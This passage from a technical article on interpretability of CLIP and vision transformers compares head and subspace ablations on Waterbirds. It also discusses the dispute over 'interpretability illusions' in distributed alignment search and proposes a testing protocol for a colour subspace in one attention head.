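| MaxViT | 77.7 → 81.4 | 87.5 → 88.7 |
| DINO | 80.0 → 91.1 | 90.0 → 93.8 |
| Swin | 83.4 → 87.1 | 92.7 → 94.4 |
| DINOv2 | 96.7 → 97.8 | 98.3 → 98.6 |

Every model improved, although DINOv2 had almost no room for improvement. This is good evidence that the location score finds components that encode the background, including in models without a text encoder.

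Of these results, only Gentile and colleagues' compares parts of heads with whole heads. With SITH, they set the singular values of all background-related directions to zero. They compared this with zeroing whole heads chosen using TextSpan, and with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen singular values, averaged over five runs.

| Edit to ViT-L/14 | Overall accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
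| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random singular values | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Background directions (SITH) | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The labels evidently help, since random directions made the model slightly worse. But the advantage of directions over whole heads is 2.6 points, and the standard test set has 642 pictures in each of its two waterbird groups. If one of those is the worst group, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Both edits were tested on the same pictures, so the difference between them may be more certain than that standard error implies, but it is still small.

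### Why the figures don't compare across papers

The three methods' final scores are not a fair basis for ranking them, because the experiments did not all ablate components in the same way. In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each head's contribution with its average and scored 72.9, higher than SITH's 70.6 for directions. Both results come from nearly identical starting points in a ViT-L/14 trained on the same data. When Gentile and colleagues recomputed the whole-head comparison with zeros, which also delete the constant part of a head's output, the score was 68.0. The two whole-head results therefore differ by 4.9 points, nearly twice the 2.6-point gap between zeroing whole heads and SITH's directions, though other differences in the set-up may contribute. A fairer experiment would reset only the background directions to their average and compare that with mean-ablating whole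 heads.

CLIP's 74.4% in 2024 came from a smaller model, ViT-B/16, tested on the rebuilt pictures, where its accuracy before editing was 50.7%. The ViT-B/16 in the 2023 experiment started from 45.6%, and the ViT-B/32 in the study that steered CLIP with autoencoder features started from 22.4%. The papers also differ in how they choose what to remove (by hand, by a score or by a language model) and in how much they remove, so accuracies are safe to compare only within one table.

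### What better accuracy leaves open

An edit can improve the worst group and still remove much besides the background. The results for all four groups give a little more information than the worst one. For CLIP, Balasubramanian and colleagues report:

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 92.0 | 81.4 |
| Waterbird on land | 50.7 | 74.6 |
| Landbird on water | 53.4 | 74.4 |
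| Landbird on land | 94.8 | 85.7 |

Accuracy fell by about ten points where bird and background match. Some loss is inevitable because the background had been helping, but damage to the representation of the bird would also lower accuracy. A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, can separate the two effects. Suppose the model's score for the correct answer is the evidence from the bird, plus the evidence from the background if it matches or minus that evidence if it doesn't, plus bell-shaped noise. For waterbirds, an accuracy of 92.0% on matching backgrounds puts the average score 1.41 standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary, and 50.7% on mismatched backgrounds puts it 0.02 on the correct side. Half their sum, 0.71, is the evidence from the bird, and half their difference, 0.69, is the evidence from the background.

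After the ablation, the same calculation gives 0.78 for the bird and 0.12 for the background. For landbirds, the bird stays at 0.86 while the background falls from 0.77 to 0.21. If the assumptions hold, the ablation removed roughly three quarters or more of the background's influence and left the evidence about the bird intact. That is a better result than the ten-point losses suggest.

Even so, the test covers only what helps to tell a waterbird from a landbird. The ten components could also have carried the season, lighting or colour of the picture, and deleting that information would leave these four numbers unchanged. So a subspace that held both place and colour could do as well on Waterbirds as one that held only place. One could check this by training probes on the removed part for the background, the kind of bird and attributes such as colour, and by giving the images the same treatment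 as the rendered objects above.

### An edit that works through an unused pathway

A subtler weakness of swaps is that they can change a model's answer exactly as predicted even when the model doesn't normally use the swapped direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number. It turns the input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and computes the output $2h_2 + h_3$. Each hidden number has a different status:

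- $h_1$ varies with the input, but the output ignores it. It is disconnected.
- $h_2$ could change the output, but it is always zero. It is dormant.
- $h_3$ carries the signal.

The direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ is (0.71, 0.71, 0). If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by 4 in the first coordinate. Swapping along the halfway direction projects that difference onto it, which adds 2 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the base vector. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if $h_3$ had been swapped. The disconnected $h_1$ supplies the information and the dormant $h_2$ supplies the effect, although swapping either one alone would not change the output.

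Hidden layers of MLP blocks are especially prone to this problem. In ViT-B, a block expands each token to 3,072 numbers and then multiplies them by a matrix that returns 768. The output can depend on at most 768 independent directions, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, or three quarters, form the matrix's null space, the set of directions that it maps to zero. Activations along these directions have no effect on later layers, but they still vary with colour and shape. Distributed alignment search can combine one of these disconnected directions with a dormant one. The proportion is the same in ViT-L/14, where the null space has at least 3,072 of 4,096 dimensions.

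The experimental evidence comes from GPT-2 Small, whose MLP blocks have the same sizes as ViT-B's. Makelov and colleagues had the model complete each sentence with the name that appears in it only once, and used distributed alignment search to find a single direction for the order of the names. To check the result, they removed the part of the direction that lies in the null space and swapped along the remaining part alone. The middle column shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

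| What they swapped | Preference reduced by | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of an MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in that hidden layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP layer loses most of its effect without the part that supposedly does nothing, while the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect. The first row is also a warning, because swapping one direction in the hidden layer cut the preference for the correct answer almost in half, even though swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened it. Swapping that one direction also pushed the block's output to values that the model doesn't normally produce.

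### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the inventors of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their strongest point is that the null-space check can reject a correct direction. They apply it to $h_3$ in the toy network, which both sides accept as the real direction. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the part of $h_3$ that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the part in the null space is (0, −0.4, 0.8). Swapping along the first part alone keeps only 20% of the effect. With inputs 1 and 5, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

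This happens because the directions in which real inputs vary may not match the directions that later weights respond to. A large drop in the check is a reason to suspect an illusion, but doesn't prove one by itself. Makelov and colleagues similarly concede that, in their example, rotating the hidden layer's axes swaps the "illusory" direction and the real one. They argue that a real model would be different because such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer with other components.

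Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments. They argue that a swap that changes only 4.2% of the answers reveals no structure, since GPT-2 answers 91.6% of the sentences correctly. They point out that the other measure can show a large effect even when the answer stays the same. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for that name halves, but the model still chooses it. In a further experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction fitted this way may only reproduce the source example's answer, and that training and test examples should be separate.

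The two sides are closer on the practical question than their titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues hold that the MLP layer plays no real part in tracking the order of the names, and Wu and colleagues conclude that its activations carry hardly any information about that order. Neither would accept the direction found in that layer as the model's own representation of it.

Their disagreement about measures matters more for single heads. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the shift in preference because a model often adds up the same signal from several components. Three components that each shift the preference by half can reverse it together, though none can do so alone. Wu and colleagues' results illustrate this. When they trained a direction separately in each attention head of one layer, swaps changed 0% of the answers for every head. Swaps changed less than 20% for the two most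 important heads together and about 48% for the layer's whole attention output. Counting only changed answers would have meant dismissing every head. For a head in CLIP, the shares of the margin described above are more sensitive, but they need to be reported with the size of the total effect, because a large share of a negligible effect is not a meaningful result.

### How exposed are contributions?

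Searching in a component's contribution instead of an MLP block's hidden layer avoids the largest null space, because the block's output matrix has already discarded it. A smaller one remains in ViT-L/14, where the final projection reduces 1,024 dimensions to 768, so at least 256 directions of a contribution have no direct effect on the output. Projecting the contribution into the joint image-text space before searching avoids these too.

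However, a narrow test can recreate the problem. The margin between "blue" and "red" depends on only one of the 64 dimensions of a head's output, the direction of the vector $g$. A search that optimises this single margin can combine $g$ with colour information from any of the other 63, even if the head's output never varies along $g$ when colours change. Testing with many colour words at once mostly prevents this, because each further pair of colours adds a direction along which the subspace must give the correct result.

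The dispute is part of a wider debate about causal abstraction, the theory that a simple account of a computation describes a network correctly if swaps in the network have the effects that the account predicts. The 2025 paper *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* discusses how interventions often create internal states that no real input would produce. It treats these changes as harmless if they stay in directions that have no effect through later weights, and as dangerous if they activate dormant pathways. In these terms, the swap in the toy network does both at once. A practical safeguard is to measure how far each swapped output lies from its nearest natural outputs and compare that with the usual distance between natural outputs.

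A successful swap is weaker evidence when the search has more freedom. Distributed alignment search may only rotate the axes. If it could use any reversible function, it could in principle decode the whole image from the head's output, change the object's colour and encode the image again. The swap would then succeed in any component that retained enough information, even if colour had no separate subspace there. A successful swap is therefore most informative when the subspace is linear and small, and when the same search fails on a network with random weights.

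### A protocol for one head and one attribute

The following procedure combines these tests for colour in a single head of ViT-L/14, such as the colour head 23.8. The thresholds are suggestions, but it is important to fix them before looking at the results.

1. **Make the images.** Render single objects with CLEVR's software in 5 colours, 3 shapes, 2 materials and 2 sizes, which gives 60 combinations. Fifty random positions for each give 3,000 images for finding the subspace. Render two more sets of the same size, one to train the probes and one for the final tests.
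2. **Test the whole head.** Record its 64 coordinates for every image. Check that a probe can read colour from them, and that swapping the head's whole output moves CLIP's colour margins by a measurable amount. If it doesn't, stop here, or test several colour heads together.
3. **Find the subspace.** Use any of the earlier methods, on the first set of images only. Five colours need at most four dimensions, so a larger subspace needs a reason.
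4. **Read both parts.** Compute $r$ for colour, shape, material, size and position, inside the subspace and in the remainder. A good result would be at least 0.9 for colour inside and at most 0.1 for everything else inside, with colour at most 0.1 in the remainder. Then train the colour probe on cubes and spheres and test it on cylinders.
5. **Swap the inside part.** Choose pairs of images that differ in every attribute. Measure the shares of the colour, shape and material effects, using all ten pairs of colour words and several phrasings. Repeat with the remainder, and report the total effect in both cases.
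6. **Remove the inside part.** Reset it to its average, and compare the losses in colour and shape judgements with those from mean-ablating the whole head.
7. **Run the controls.** Repeat steps 4 to 6 with 1,000 random subspaces of the same dimension and with random sets of principal components that hold the same variance. Also repeat the search with the colour labels shuffled, and on a model with random weights, to see how good a subspace the method finds by chance.
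8. **Look for unused pathways.** Check that the swapped outputs lie as close to natural outputs as natural outputs lie to each other, and that each direction in the subspace varies with colour when the model runs normally.
9. **Change the images.** Without refitting the subspace, repeat the tests on photographs of objects in several colours.

The next step depends on which tests fail. If colour can still be read from the remainder, the subspace is probably too small, or the head stores colour twice. If shape can be read from the subspace, and from every alternative that keeps colour, the two concepts may share directions in this head, and the oblique projections described earlier become worth using despite the noise they add. If the subspace passes every probe test but the swap has no more effect than a random one, the head contains colour information that CLIP's output doesn't use directly,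 and one would have to trace it into later layers.
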